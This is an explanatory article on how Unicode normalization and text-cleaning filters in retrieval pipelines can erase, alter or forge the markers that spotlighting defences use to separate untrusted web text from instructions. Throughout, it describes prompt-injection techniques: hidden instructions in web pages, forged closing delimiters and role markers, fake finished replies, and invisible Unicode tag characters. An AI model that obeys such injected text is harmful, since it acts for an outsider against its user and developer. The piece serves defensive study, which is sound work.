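# How text normalization can erase the markers that separate instructions from data in language-model systems

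## How trusted instructions and untrusted text share one prompt

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. Products built on these models usually assemble the prompt from several sources. The developer supplies standing instructions, the user supplies a request, and software adds any documents needed to answer it. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, such as one of those documents, that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Many defences mark the outside text inside the prompt so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. But the marks are themselves characters or tokens, so other software in the system can delete them, change them or accidentally create them before the prompt reaches the model.

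### From web page to prompt

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a long web page. A program fetches the page as HTML, the web's markup language, including menus, scripts, comments and metadata that visitors don't see. A converter reduces the HTML to plain text. Developers accept this step because markup takes up a lot of space. In *PIXELRAG* (2026), a comparison of ways to give web pages to models, a pipeline using raw HTML retrieved the right passages about as often as one using plain text, but it did worse on nearly every benchmark because the tags overwhelmed the model reading them.

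The next step is a Unicode clean-up. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many characters that look alike or are invisible on a screen, so developers convert text to a standard form before they use it. The clean-up in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, turns curly quotation marks and long dashes into plain ones, strips accents, deletes every invisible formatting character and collapses runs of spaces.

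A chunker then cuts the text into passages short enough to search, and a retrieval step scores them against the user's request and keeps the best few. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tessera*, describe this as the standard arrangement for web pages. In the version they studied, the model received three passages of 1,024 tokens each, where a token is a numbered unit that stands for a word or part of one. Prompt assembly pastes the chosen passages into a template next to the developer's instructions and the user's request. Last, a tokenizer converts the finished text into tokens, and the model receives only their numbers.

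Products differ in the details, and may skip chunking and retrieval when a page is short. *LARAG* (2026), a study of search in hyperlinked technical manuals, uses nearly the same stages, and the plain-text version of its pipeline discards every link and anchor at the first stage. Most stages change the text, and the developer who writes the defence has often written few of them.

### Why developers mark untrusted text

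Anyone can publish a web page, so web pages are untrusted text, which means outsiders can write what the system reads. If a user asks for a summary of a page that contains an instruction for AI systems to drop their task and recommend a certain product, the model may follow it. The user has no part in this attack and may never see the instruction.

Such sentences exist on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Across all their sources, they judged 87% of the injections invisible to human visitors. Google also found injections in ordinary HTML from Common Crawl, along with many more false alarms from articles about prompt injection.

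They then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that were asked to summarize the page. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when given plain text, 1.1% when given a structured snapshot of the rendered page, 1.1% when given HTML, and 0.2% when given the raw server response. The researchers attribute the difference to clues that the injection was hidden in the page, which conversion to plain text removes. The HTML and raw figures are hard to interpret because a fifth to a quarter of those runs failed, mostly when the page exceeded the model's input limit. The snapshot comparison is easier to interpret, with errors in only 3.5% of runs. Conversion to plain text therefore seems to remove some of the page's own evidence of where text came from, even when a developer has added no markers.

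Hines, Lopez and colleagues, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a 2024 paper from Microsoft, attribute prompt injection to models operating on "boundary-less streams of tokens". The instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all sit in one sequence. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a developer can send the command and the user's data separately and the database engine will never run the data as a command. A language model enforces no such separation and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C describes marking data as one of the methods that try to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and he doubts that any of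 them will remove the problem.

Developers mark untrusted text because doing so takes little effort and can lower the risk that a model will follow malicious instructions in it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. It advises developers to put untrusted data in dedicated blocks or, if these are unavailable, in a structured format such as JSON or XML. OpenAI warns that without such formatting, it can be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish malicious instructions from the developer's own.

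A marker is any character, string or token that indicates to the model where untrusted text is or who wrote a passage. A marker at the start or end of a passage is a delimiter. Hines and colleagues prefer a method they call datamarking, which spreads a marker through the whole text, for example by replacing every space with it. In these schemes, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) include a description of the marker and an instruction not to obey the text it marks. The marker and its description must match when they reach the model.

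### The telephone comparison

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to the telephone network of the mid-twentieth century. Exchanges sent control signals as tones over the same lines that carried voices, which is called in-band signalling. Anyone who could produce the right tone could send the network commands. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts how a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the 2,600-hertz tone that let callers use AT&T pay phones for free. AT&T could change its tones or make them more complex, but the weakness lasted until SS7, a new system that became a standard in the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel.

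The comparison with telephone signaling holds on the central point, because control and content share a channel in both systems, so whoever supplies content can imitate control. Hines and colleagues liken their marking methods, called spotlighting, to giving control tones a separate range of frequencies, which stops ordinary speech from triggering the exchange by accident but doesn't stop someone from imitating the tones deliberately. The 2,600-hertz control tone lay well within the range telephone lines used for voices, roughly 300 to 3,500 hertz, which is why callers could send it. Hines and colleagues' view that prompts are more vulnerable than telephone lines were, because instructions and data share even the same "frequency space", therefore seems overstated.

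Long-distance telephone lines had earlier signalled with direct current, which repeaters and other equipment along the line could distort or block. Tones replaced it because any line that could carry a voice could carry them. A control signal works only if it survives the equipment between the two ends. Similarly, a marker has to survive every program that handles the text after a developer inserts the marker and before the text reaches the model.

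The comparison fails because a telephone exchange listened for particular tones, while a model has no such detector. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from the style of a passage, even where its label contradicts the style. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models can treat an inexact delimiter as a real one where a strict parser would reject it. A damaged marker may therefore keep some of its effect, and a counterfeit marker can work without being an exact copy.

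The telephone companies' fix does not work for language models either. A telephone exchange did not need to act on what callers said, but an assistant can summarize a page only if the page's words affect its output. Schneier thinks this is why nobody can yet separate a model's data from its commands. Hines and colleagues would like a separate channel for instructions, but they see no straightforward way to build one with current model designs. They consider training models on structured prompts a promising way to imitate one.

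### Erasure, alteration and forging

The following notation, which is not taken from the works above, helps distinguish the possible failures. Let x be a piece of untrusted text, m the marking step, and T everything that later software does to the text before it reaches the model. Then m(x) is the marked text and T(m(x)) is what the model receives. The defence works as its designer intended only if T(m(x)) still carries the marker that the system prompt describes.

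Hines and colleagues illustrate datamarking with a sentence that begins "In this manner". Their marking step puts a caret in place of each space, which gives "In^this^manner", and the system prompt warns the model that carets run through the document and that it should take no new instructions from text marked this way. Now let T be a clean-up routine that replaces punctuation with spaces, as routines that prepare text for search often do. The carets become spaces again and the model receives "In this manner". This is erasure:

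T(m(x)) = T(x)

The equation means that marking made no difference, so nobody could tell from the text that arrived whether the marking step had run. Whether this happens depends on small details, such as how a routine defines punctuation. Common programming lists of punctuation include the caret, but Unicode classes it as a symbol, so a routine that uses Unicode's punctuation categories would leave "In^this^manner" unchanged.

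Alteration changes the marker so that it no longer matches its description in the system prompt. For example, a routine that turned carets into hyphens would produce "In-this-manner", while the system prompt would still describe carets. A routine that deleted punctuation would produce "Inthismanner", which is a borderline case. The carets are gone, but the equation for erasure does not hold, because T(x) still has its spaces. The fused words are a trace of the marking, but the system prompt doesn't mention them. How much protection an altered marker still gives depends on the model and has to be tested.

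In forging, by contrast, T(x) contains a marker although x never went through m. This can happen by accident, as when a developer encloses documents between « and » and a French page contains a quotation. The page already includes the closing mark, so under a literal reading of the system prompt, the document ends there. T can also create markers that the original page lacked. A routine that maps look-alike characters onto one standard character turns the look-alikes into markers if that standard character is the marker, and checking the original page for markers would miss them.

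The harm a forged marker does depends on what the marker means. An extra caret in a datamarked document only labels untrusted text as untrusted again. But a forged closing delimiter, or a forged marker for the start of a user's message, makes an outsider's words appear to come from someone the model should obey.

T depends on where in the pipeline the developer adds m. If the developer marks the page as soon as it arrives, the marker passes through all six later stages, from HTML conversion to tokenization. If the developer adds the marker during prompt assembly, it still passes through the tokenizer and any processing that the company hosting the model applies to incoming text.

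### Why the failure is quiet

None of this has to raise an error. The punctuation routine worked as its programmers intended, taking in valid text and returning valid text. When a database query loses a quotation mark, the engine usually rejects it because the query is no longer grammatical. A prompt has no required grammar, so losing its markers doesn't make it invalid, and unless a developer adds a check, no stage compares the description in the system prompt with the text that arrived. The page is still readable, if anything more so without the markers, and the user still gets a correct summary.

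Hua and colleagues give an example of a similar loss, in which a user asks who produced the film of *Willy Wonka*. The source page named two producers in a list inside a table cell, but the converter dropped the list, so the passage that reached the model had nothing after "Produced by". The model answered with the director's name. No error appeared, and Hua and colleagues point out that stages after the index cannot detect what extraction has lost. A careful user could have caught this loss because the answer was wrong, but losing a marker does not change the answer to an ordinary request.

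Even pages that contain injections would seldom reveal the problem. The figures from Khodayari and colleagues imply that about eight pages in a million contain injections, and the models they tested followed the injected text in 3.9% of plain-text runs. Together, these rates imply roughly three hijacked summaries for every ten million pages picked at random. The estimate is crude because the search looked for known phrasings and so undercounts injections, the test covered one task, and an attacker targeting a particular assistant would choose the page deliberately. Still, it suggests that a developer who watches normal traffic learns almost nothing about whether the markers still reach the model.

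Logs can also mislead, because one written at the marking step will show "In^this^manner" even if later steps change the text. Even a log of the final text may not show what the model received. Many models have reserved tokens, which their makers set aside for structure such as the start of a message. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that the characters of such a marker can reach the model either as one reserved token or as several ordinary ones. The request, the served text and the audit log look the same in both cases, and only the token numbers differ.

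## Spotlighting: marking untrusted text inside the prompt

In a 2023 video course on prompting, presented in partnership with OpenAI, Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng advised developers to put untrusted text between delimiters, such as triple backticks, to help avoid prompt injection. Willison (2023) replied in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection* that such delimiters are easy to defeat, because an attacker can type backticks too and fake the end of the document. Willison thought developers could prevent this by first stripping delimiters from the untrusted text, or by generating random ones for every request.

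Another of his demonstrations is harder to counter because it left the delimiters intact. The text between them imitated a finished reply to the developer's request and then made a different request, which the model followed.

Hines and colleagues cite his post in their paper on spotlighting and agree that delimiters are weak. Their methods are delimiting, datamarking and encoding, each of which changes the text more than the one before. Some of these techniques had already appeared in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023).

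### Delimiting

The example system prompt for delimiting instructs the model to summarize a document, states that « comes before the document and » after it, and instructs the model never to obey instructions between those symbols. The model then receives "« In this manner »", with the document unchanged.

This marking is fragile for a long document because it depends on two symbols, and every later stage has to keep both at the document's edges. If a clean-up routine drops the closing symbol, nothing shows the model where the document ends and the developer's words resume. If software splits the document into passages after marking, the middle passages have no symbol.

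Hines and colleagues printed the symbols as << and >> in March 2024, but the conference version from that October has « and ». Some typesetting software automatically joins two less-than signs into a single «, which may explain the change. A developer who copied the system prompt from one version and the symbols from the other would have a mismatch before sending the first request.

Hines and colleagues include delimiting for comparison but advise against using it, because anyone who learns the system prompt can write the same symbols. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train models to resist prompt injection, still uses delimiting as its version of spotlighting. A result reported for "spotlighting" may therefore be about delimiting, the variant its inventors advise against.

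### Datamarking

Datamarking replaces the spaces in untrusted text with a marker, so "In this manner" becomes "In^this^manner". Because the markers appear throughout the text, not just at its two ends, a passage cut from the middle still carries its carets, and if a few go missing, the others remain.

Later stages have to keep the interleaved marks and must not restore the spaces. They also have to handle documents without spaces, because a program that splits text at spaces would treat a whole marked page as one word.

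Copying can alter this marker as well. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) prints the example with a modifier circumflex (ˆ, U+02C6) where the conference paper's sample prompt has the keyboard caret (^, U+005E). Software treats these as different characters, though a reader would hardly notice the change.

Hines and colleagues point out that if only spaces are marked, injected text without spaces receives no marks. They recommend putting marks at random points between tokens, since even text without spaces divides into tokens. They also say datamarking may be ineffective for some inputs, such as program code. Google's version, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), inserts a special control token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. This roughly doubles the tokens in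 the untrusted part of the prompt, typically adding 100 to 200.

### Encoding

Encoding rewrites the entire document. The main example uses base64, a standard way to write any data with only 64 characters: the upper-case and lower-case letters, the digits, + and /. Base64 turns every three bytes (24 bits) into four characters of six bits each. "In " (with its space) becomes "SW4g", and "In this manner" becomes "SW4gdGhpcyBtYW5uZXI=". The equals sign is padding that fills out the last group when the number of bytes isn't a multiple of three.

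The system prompt states that the document is in base64 and instructs the model to decode and summarize it, without altering its instructions in response to anything in the document. The model receives only the encoded string and has to decode it itself, without the help of a separate program.

Later stages have to keep letter case, because upper-case and lower-case letters stand for different values in base64. If a routine changes "SW4g" to "sw4g", the result decodes to an invalid byte, a control code and a space. Later stages should also keep the padding, because many decoders reject a string that is missing it, although a language model may still decode it. Changing + or / also corrupts the text.

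Damage to an encoded document is easier to notice than missing carets, because a page in lower-cased base64 would probably yield nonsense, while a page that has lost its carets still yields a good summary. Encoding could still fail unnoticed if a later stage recognized the base64 and decoded it, since the model would then receive the plain page.

Hines and colleagues reject a simpler encoding, ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Since the alphabet has 26 letters, applying it twice restores the original text, or m(m(x)) = x in the notation introduced earlier. If an outsider submits text already in ROT13, the defence turns it into plain English. In 2025, Microsoft nevertheless listed ROT13 beside base64 as an example of a suitable encoding. Hines and colleagues prefer base64, which they call a "one-way transformation". That term is wrong, since anyone can reverse base64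 and the model has to reverse it to read the text. The advantage of base64 is that its output contains no spaces or ordinary punctuation, so an outsider can't submit a page that the encoding turns into normal sentences.

### The 2024 experiment

Hines and colleagues tested the variants on 1,000 synthetic documents they generated. Each contained a variation on one simple attack, which urged the model to forget its earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. The models were text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. All are far behind today's models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

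With GPT-3.5-Turbo and no defence, the attack succeeded on about 60% of documents in the delimiting test. Telling the model not to take instructions from the document barely changed this rate, and adding delimiters cut it by about half. In the datamarking test, the success rate fell from about 50% to 3.1% for summaries and was 8.0% for question answering. Encoding lowered the rates to 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for question answering.

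Datamarking did better on the other models. On text-davinci-003, it cut the rate for summaries from 40% to zero. For questions, the rate was zero on text-davinci-003 and 1.0% on GPT-4. Zero successes in 1,000 trials would normally suggest a true rate below about 0.3%, but these documents all carried versions of the same attack, so that bound is weak evidence about other attacks.

The team then measured how marking affects performance on ordinary tasks. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard tests, covering questions about a passage, yes-or-no questions, word meanings and the sentiment of film reviews. Encoding did little harm to GPT-4's scores on most of the tests, but it greatly lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores because that model made mistakes in decoding. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models, and only after testing it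 on the intended task. In all other cases, they recommend at least datamarking.

These drawbacks complicate the paper's best-known claim, that spotlighting cut attack success from more than 50% to below 2% with minimal impact on the task. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding got below 2%, and it also made the model worse at its tasks. Some of the apparent protection may have come from this loss of ability, since a model that can't read a document properly can't properly read an instruction injected into it either. Datamarking on GPT-4 fits the claim better, at least for questions, although the team measured datamarking's effect on ordinary tasks only with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

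Another result suggests the test was fairly easy. When Hines and colleagues added a few examples of injections being ignored to the system prompt, without any marking, GPT-3.5-Turbo's attack success rate fell below 5%, close to the datamarking result. They distrust this figure because their examples resembled the attacks in the test set, and they expect marking to generalize better. But the experiment doesn't test that expectation, because it used only variations of one kind of attack.

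A keyword payload makes it easy to see whether an attack worked. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the keyword took over the whole reply. If the model wrote a proper summary and also mentioned the keyword, they counted the attack as a failure. This measures whether the model abandons its task, but many real attackers would be satisfied with less, such as a link added to an otherwise normal summary. The team reports the same trends under a looser measure that counts any effect on the reply.

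The choice of measure may also help explain why the earlier paper, *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, found more capable models more vulnerable, while GPT-4 tended to have the lowest attack success rates in the spotlighting experiment. According to Hines and colleagues, the earlier paper's measure was closer to the looser one. A capable model might well detect an injection and mention it while still finishing its task.

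Checking for a keyword also can't show whether a model would follow a document's instruction to send an email or delete a file. It doesn't test injected text that resembles the user's own request, such as an instruction in a page about phones to summarize one brand favorably. Hines and colleagues discuss attackers who know the system prompt, but they tested only a fixed set of documents, with no attacks adapted to the markers.

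### Why marking might help

Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting works. They suspect that clearer boundaries help the model avoid taking instructions from the wrong place. If that is right, the protection depends on how the model responds to the description in the system prompt.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes this dependence exact with a computer-checked proof. Suppose that m is a marking that never turns two different texts into the same one, so that it has an inverse, m⁻¹. Let f be a model that obeys injections in plain text. Now define another model, g, that first undoes the marking and then behaves like f:

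g(m(x)) = f(m⁻¹(m(x))) = f(x)

So for every such marking there is a possible model that it doesn't protect at all. But the system in the proof is secure with a model that never obeys marked content. Whether spotlighting is safe therefore depends on the model, and the design of the marking can't settle it. Base64 is one such marking. A model that decodes it fluently can summarize the page well, but it can also read the injected instruction, and then only its training to follow the system prompt keeps it from obeying that instruction.

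*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that, in Google's experiments, the inserted tokens worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text. This made the model less likely to read the text as an instruction but left it legible enough to summarize. The researchers expect the method to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a whole word and so can't be split.

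The two explanations imply different effects from altering a marker. If the model relies on the description, turning every caret into a hyphen could remove much of the protection. If the marks work by interrupting words, hyphens might work nearly as well. Deleting the marks would weaken the protection under either explanation.

### Random markers

Hines and colleagues note that defenders have to assume an attacker has read the system prompt, so they suggest choosing a new marker before every call to the model. The program makes the marker from k characters drawn at random from a set of N, writes it into the system prompt and marks the document with it. A single guess then has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of being right.

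A standard English keyboard has 32 punctuation marks and symbols. With five of them, the number of possible markers is

32⁵ = 33,554,432

or about 34 million. A leaked system prompt is then of little use for imitating the marker, because the next request will almost certainly have a different one.

The calculation assumes that later software keeps all N characters distinct. Suppose a developer avoids punctuation, which clean-up routines often remove, and draws five letters from the 52 upper-case and lower-case ones. That gives 52⁵ = 380,204,032 possible markers. If a later stage converts the document to lower case, only 26⁵ = 11,881,376 remain, which is still enough to protect against guessing. The more serious problem is that most markers no longer match their description in the system prompt, unless the prompt was also converted to lower case.

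Randomizing delimiters makes them harder to forge, but it doesn't stop normalization from erasing them. It also doesn't prevent the attack Willison demonstrated, which used a fake finished reply and never used the delimiter. Microsoft describes its delimiters as randomized, though its printed example uses the fixed symbols << and >>.

### The advice to use U+E000

The experiments showed little difference between marking characters, so a developer can choose one for practical reasons. Hines and colleagues suggest starting with U+E000, a character from Unicode's Private Use Area. They describe it as "guaranteed not to be present" in input text and add that a program can remove it without error if it is present.

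The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, explains that private-use characters are assigned characters meant for exchange between people who agree on what they mean. They are common in East Asian computing, where users define characters that the standard set lacks. U+E000 is the first character in the part of the private-use area set aside by convention for end users. A document could use it for a rare character in someone's name, and removing it would damage the name.

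The Unicode Consortium guarantees that it will never give U+E000 a standard meaning and that all four official normalization forms will leave the character unchanged. The second guarantee is useful for a marker, but it covers only those four forms. The Consortium expressly allows other transformations, such as a company's own routine that maps U+E000 to the letter "a". Some common filters delete U+E000.

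For signals inside a program, the Unicode Consortium prefers noncharacters, 66 code points that will never stand for any character. Valid text may still contain them, so a program can't assume they are absent. When a program receives one from outside, the Consortium considers it good practice to replace it with U+FFFD, a visible error character. A marker made of noncharacters could therefore be replaced before it reaches a model that another company hosts.

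Any character a developer chooses as a marker might already appear in the page. The developer has to check for it before marking the page and, if it's there, remove it or choose a different marker.

### Spotlighting in Microsoft's products

Microsoft offers spotlighting as a preview feature in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. In its current documentation, Microsoft describes only the encoding variant, which converts documents to base64 so that the model trusts them less than the user's request or the system prompt. The feature is off by default and works only when developers use a model through the Chat Completions API.

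Spotlighting has no separate charge, but base64 adds tokens to a document, which can raise the bill and push large documents over the input limit. The text grows by about a third even before tokenization. Microsoft also warns that the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its replies unprompted. It suggests telling the model not to, or turning spotlighting off if the remarks bother users.

The service does the encoding itself, after the developer's own HTML conversion and clean-up, so those steps can't damage the base64. But the platform's check for injected instructions in documents still relies on a text marker to identify which part of a prompt is a document. Microsoft tells developers to put each document between an opening and a closing "documents" tag, all inside triple quotation marks. It also tells them to write special characters in the document as codes, so that "José" becomes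 "Jos\u00E9" and the safety system can parse it. A routine that strips HTML tags after this step would remove the "documents" tags, and the check would no longer have a marked document to examine.

Microsoft calls spotlighting a probabilistic defence, meaning it makes attacks less likely to succeed but may not stop every one. It combines spotlighting with fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data whatever the model does. Microsoft announced the preview as a way to catch malicious instructions before they reach an agent, a system in which the model can take actions with tools. But its overview of Foundry's safety controls lists spotlighting as available for models and not for agents. A developer can assign an agent a set of controls that includes spotlighting, but spotlighting then has no effect.

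## What Unicode normalization and character filters do to markers

The Unicode standard defines normalization as four specific operations, none of which changes the guillemets (« and »), carets, U+E000 or base64 described in the previous section. Programmers often use the word for the whole clean-up stage of a pipeline, and the damage to these markers comes from other filters in that stage.

### Code points and categories

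A character's code point is its number in Unicode, written as U+ followed by four to six hexadecimal digits. The caret, for example, is U+005E. The first 128 code points match ASCII, an older standard that covers unaccented letters, digits, common punctuation and some control codes.

Each code point also has a general category, a two-letter code for its main use. The Unicode Consortium defines 30 categories in seven groups, and the first letter gives the group. The caret is Sk, a kind of symbol. The guillemets are Pi and Pf, opening and closing quotation marks, which count as punctuation. U+E000 is Co (private use), in the miscellaneous group C. That group also holds control codes (Cc), such as tabs and line breaks, and format characters (Cf), which are mostly invisible and affect how nearby text is displayed.

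The Unicode Consortium calls some of the distinctions between symbols and punctuation "somewhat arbitrary". @ and # count as punctuation, but <, > and | count as symbols. Of the 32 marks on a standard English keyboard, 23 are punctuation and nine are symbols. A program that removes punctuation by category will therefore keep some characters most people would expect it to delete.

### The four normalization forms

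Unicode often has more than one way to write the same character. The letter é can be a single code point or a plain e followed by a combining accent, a separate character that attaches to the letter before it. The two versions look the same on screen, but a program that compares code points treats them as different. Normalization converts both to the same version.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as the two versions of é, represent the same character and should look identical. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants that can look different, such as the single character for a joined "fi" and the separate letters f and i.

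The word "fiancé" illustrates all four normalization forms. It has five code points when the joined "fi" and the "é" are each a single character.

- NFD splits characters into their canonical parts. It separates the accent from the e, which gives six code points.
- NFC splits them and then recombines them, so this word returns to five. If the accent had arrived separately, NFC would have joined it to the e.
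- NFKD also splits compatibility variants. It separates the accent and replaces the joined "fi" with two letters, which gives seven.
- NFKC does the same and then rejoins the accent, but not the f and i, which gives six.

The K forms can change the meaning of a text. W3C's draft *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026) gives the example of 8½, which NFKC turns into 81⁄2. The draft describes the result as ASCII, but the slash is U+2044, a fraction slash outside ASCII. If the next step deletes all non-ASCII characters, the number becomes 812. The Unicode Consortium warns that programmers must not apply these forms "blindly" to arbitrary text.

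Normalization leaves most markers unchanged. None of the four forms alters text that is entirely ASCII, including the caret, base64 and role labels in plain English letters. NFC also leaves the first 256 code points unchanged, including the guillemets. NFKC changes some of those characters, such as ½, but not the guillemets, because they have no compatibility mapping. As the previous section explained, the forms also leave U+E000 unchanged.

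A developer who picks a more unusual delimiter can lose it to normalization. For example, all four normalization forms replace U+2329, an angle bracket from older sets of technical symbols, with U+3008, a bracket used in East Asian text, because the two are canonically equivalent.

The guarantee for ASCII also has a small gap. Joining two strings that are each in normal form can produce a string that is not. In one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, the letter a is joined to a combining circumflex, and NFC merges them into â. Similarly, if a document begins with a combining accent, normalization after prompt assembly could merge the accent with the last character of the opening delimiter. This can happen only if that character is a letter or one of a few symbols, and a line break between the delimiter and the document prevents it.

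### What NFKC does not do

NFKC does not remove invisible characters or merge letters that look alike, though some developers expect it to. The Latin a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic а (U+0430) look the same in most fonts, but Unicode has no mapping between them, so they remain different after NFKC. W3C notes that this surprises many users. Merging such letters takes a separate table of look-alikes. NFKC also does not repair the mismatch in Microsoft's printed example of datamarking, because the modifier circumflex (ˆ) has no mapping to the keyboard caret (^).

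Normalization also leaves invisible characters in place. These include the zero-width space, which marks a possible line break in languages such as Thai, and the zero-width joiner, which combines several emoji into one. They also include variation selectors, which choose a character's appearance, and tag characters, which help make certain flags. W3C states that normalization neither inserts nor removes the modifiers in emoji sequences.

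The misunderstanding may come from a related operation, NFKC_Casefold, which the Unicode Consortium designed for comparing identifiers without regard to capital letters. It applies compatibility mappings and removes differences in capitalization (case folding). It also deletes "default-ignorable" characters, which software should normally leave invisible if it does not support them. These include variation selectors, tag characters and the zero-width characters just mentioned. Running NFKC and then converting the text to lower case does not delete these characters.

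NFKC_Casefold still keeps Latin and Cyrillic letters distinct. It keeps U+E000, because private-use characters are not default-ignorable, but it corrupts base64 by lowercasing its capital letters. Replacing NFKC with NFKC_Casefold to remove hidden characters could therefore leave U+E000 spotlighting markers intact but break spotlighting that relies on base64.

### The filters in the same routine

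A clean-up routine may apply NFKC first and then several cruder operations. One common shortcut for removing control codes is to delete every character whose Unicode category begins with C. This also removes invisible format characters, U+E000, and, unless the programmer makes an exception for them, tabs and line breaks. Variation selectors remain because Unicode classes them as combining marks, in the same category as many accents, so a routine that strips accents by deleting that category removes them.

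Lower-casing can depend on language. In Turkish, the lower-case version of I is the dotless ı, so a program running with Turkish settings can put a non-ASCII letter into a marker that was entirely ASCII. Case folding can also make text longer, since it turns the German ß into "ss".

When converting text to ASCII, some programs delete non-ASCII characters, and some replace each one with a question mark. Others transliterate, which means substituting an approximate ASCII equivalent, such as << for «.

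"Removing punctuation" is just as ambiguous, since filters based on Unicode's categories and filters based on a list of ASCII marks give different results for both guillemets and carets. Some programs instead delete everything except letters, digits and spaces, which removes guillemets, carets and U+E000.

### Which markers survive

The table shows what each operation does to marked text when it runs alone. "Role markers" are labels for who wrote a message, such as the word "user" followed by a colon or enclosed in brackets. In the last column, "category" means deleting all characters in Unicode's punctuation categories, and "list" means deleting the 32 ASCII marks.

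| Marker | NFKC | Private-use deletion | ASCII-only conversion | Lower-casing | Punctuation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillemets (« ») | Kept | Kept | Lost or changed | Kept | Category: lost. List: kept |
| Caret (^) | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Category: kept. List: lost |
| U+E000 | Kept | Lost | Lost or changed | Kept | Kept by both |
| Base64 text | Kept | Kept | Kept | Changed | Category: loses any /. List: loses any +, / and = |
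| ASCII role markers | Kept | Kept | Kept | Changed if they contain capitals | Category: depends on the symbols. List: changed |

NFKC is the only operation that keeps all five markers. Lower-casing and both kinds of punctuation removal leave U+E000 intact, but private-use character filtering always deletes it.

A filter that removes punctuation by Unicode category leaves some role markers intact and alters others. A lower-case word between angle brackets and vertical bars is unchanged, because Unicode classes the brackets and bars as symbols. The filter removes underscores, square brackets and colons, which Unicode classes as punctuation.

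Whether base64 survives a filter that deletes slashes depends on the page. In base64's six-bit code, the slash stands for six ones. In ordinary ASCII text, only a question mark can produce a slash, and only when it is the third character in its group of three, so about one question mark in three does. "Is it?" becomes "SXMgaXQ/", for example. If the filter deletes a slash from the middle of a long page, the encoded text after it no longer lines up in groups of four, and a standard decoder turns it into nonsense. A developer who tested the pipeline on a page without question marks would not notice the problem.

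Random markers make the results even less predictable. The sample marker that Hines and colleagues give is #$_^%, which removal by category would reduce to $^. Suppose a program picks each of five characters independently from the 32 keyboard marks. The marker arrives whole only if all five are among the nine symbols, and it disappears only if all five are among the 23 punctuation marks:

(9/32)⁵ ≈ 0.0018 and (23/32)⁵ ≈ 0.19

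So about one marker in 570 would arrive whole and about one in five would vanish. The rest would arrive in part.

W3C recommends printable ASCII for identifiers that only software reads. The advice is reasonable for markers too, since ASCII survives the first three operations in the table.

### How a later step can forge a marker

Checking a page for existing copies of the marker works only if no later step creates new ones. Suppose a developer uses carets for datamarking, deletes any carets already in the page, and then applies NFKC. East Asian text sometimes contains a full-width caret (U+FF3E). The deletion step misses it because it has a different code point, and NFKC then converts it into an ordinary caret.

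If a filter deletes carets before normalization, the output can still contain carets, because normalization can produce new ones. Running the filter after normalization removes them all. Filtering first could also let normalization produce the characters of a closing delimiter or a role marker, which would do more harm than an extra caret.

Transliteration to ASCII can introduce markers into an ordinary page. If a developer delimits documents with << and >>, the conversion may turn the guillemets (« and ») around quotations on a French page into those same markers.

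Security engineers have long known about this kind of mistake. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses has listed it since 2006 as *CWE-180*, "validate before canonicalize", where canonicalizing means converting data to a standard form. In the entry's example, a program accepts a file path because it begins with the name of an approved folder, then resolves a later instruction in the path to go up a level and ends up outside that folder. MITRE advises programmers to decode and canonicalize input before checking it, and not to decode it twice.

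Deleting characters after a check can cause the same problem, because deletion joins the text on either side. MITRE lists this separately as "validate before filter".

One real case under CWE-180 resembles erasing a marker more than forging one. When a database encountered a character it could not convert, it also consumed the next character, which could remove an escape character from a query. An escape character makes the database treat the following quotation mark as data, so it is a marker much like a delimiter in a prompt. Without it, an attacker's text could become part of the command.

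### Hidden tag characters

Filters that delete invisible characters can remove markers, but there is good reason to use these filters. Unicode has 97 tag characters, most of which are invisible counterparts of ASCII characters. The Unicode Consortium introduced them to label the language of plain text, later advised against using them, and then brought them back for emoji. For example, the Scottish flag emoji is encoded as a black flag followed by tag characters for the region's code.

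In January 2024, the security researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT could follow instructions written in these characters. Cisco argues that the main danger is to people who review or copy text, because they cannot see what they are approving. Someone might copy a useful prompt from a public website and paste hidden instructions along with it. When Cisco described the technique, it had seen little use outside researchers' experiments but expected attackers to adopt it.

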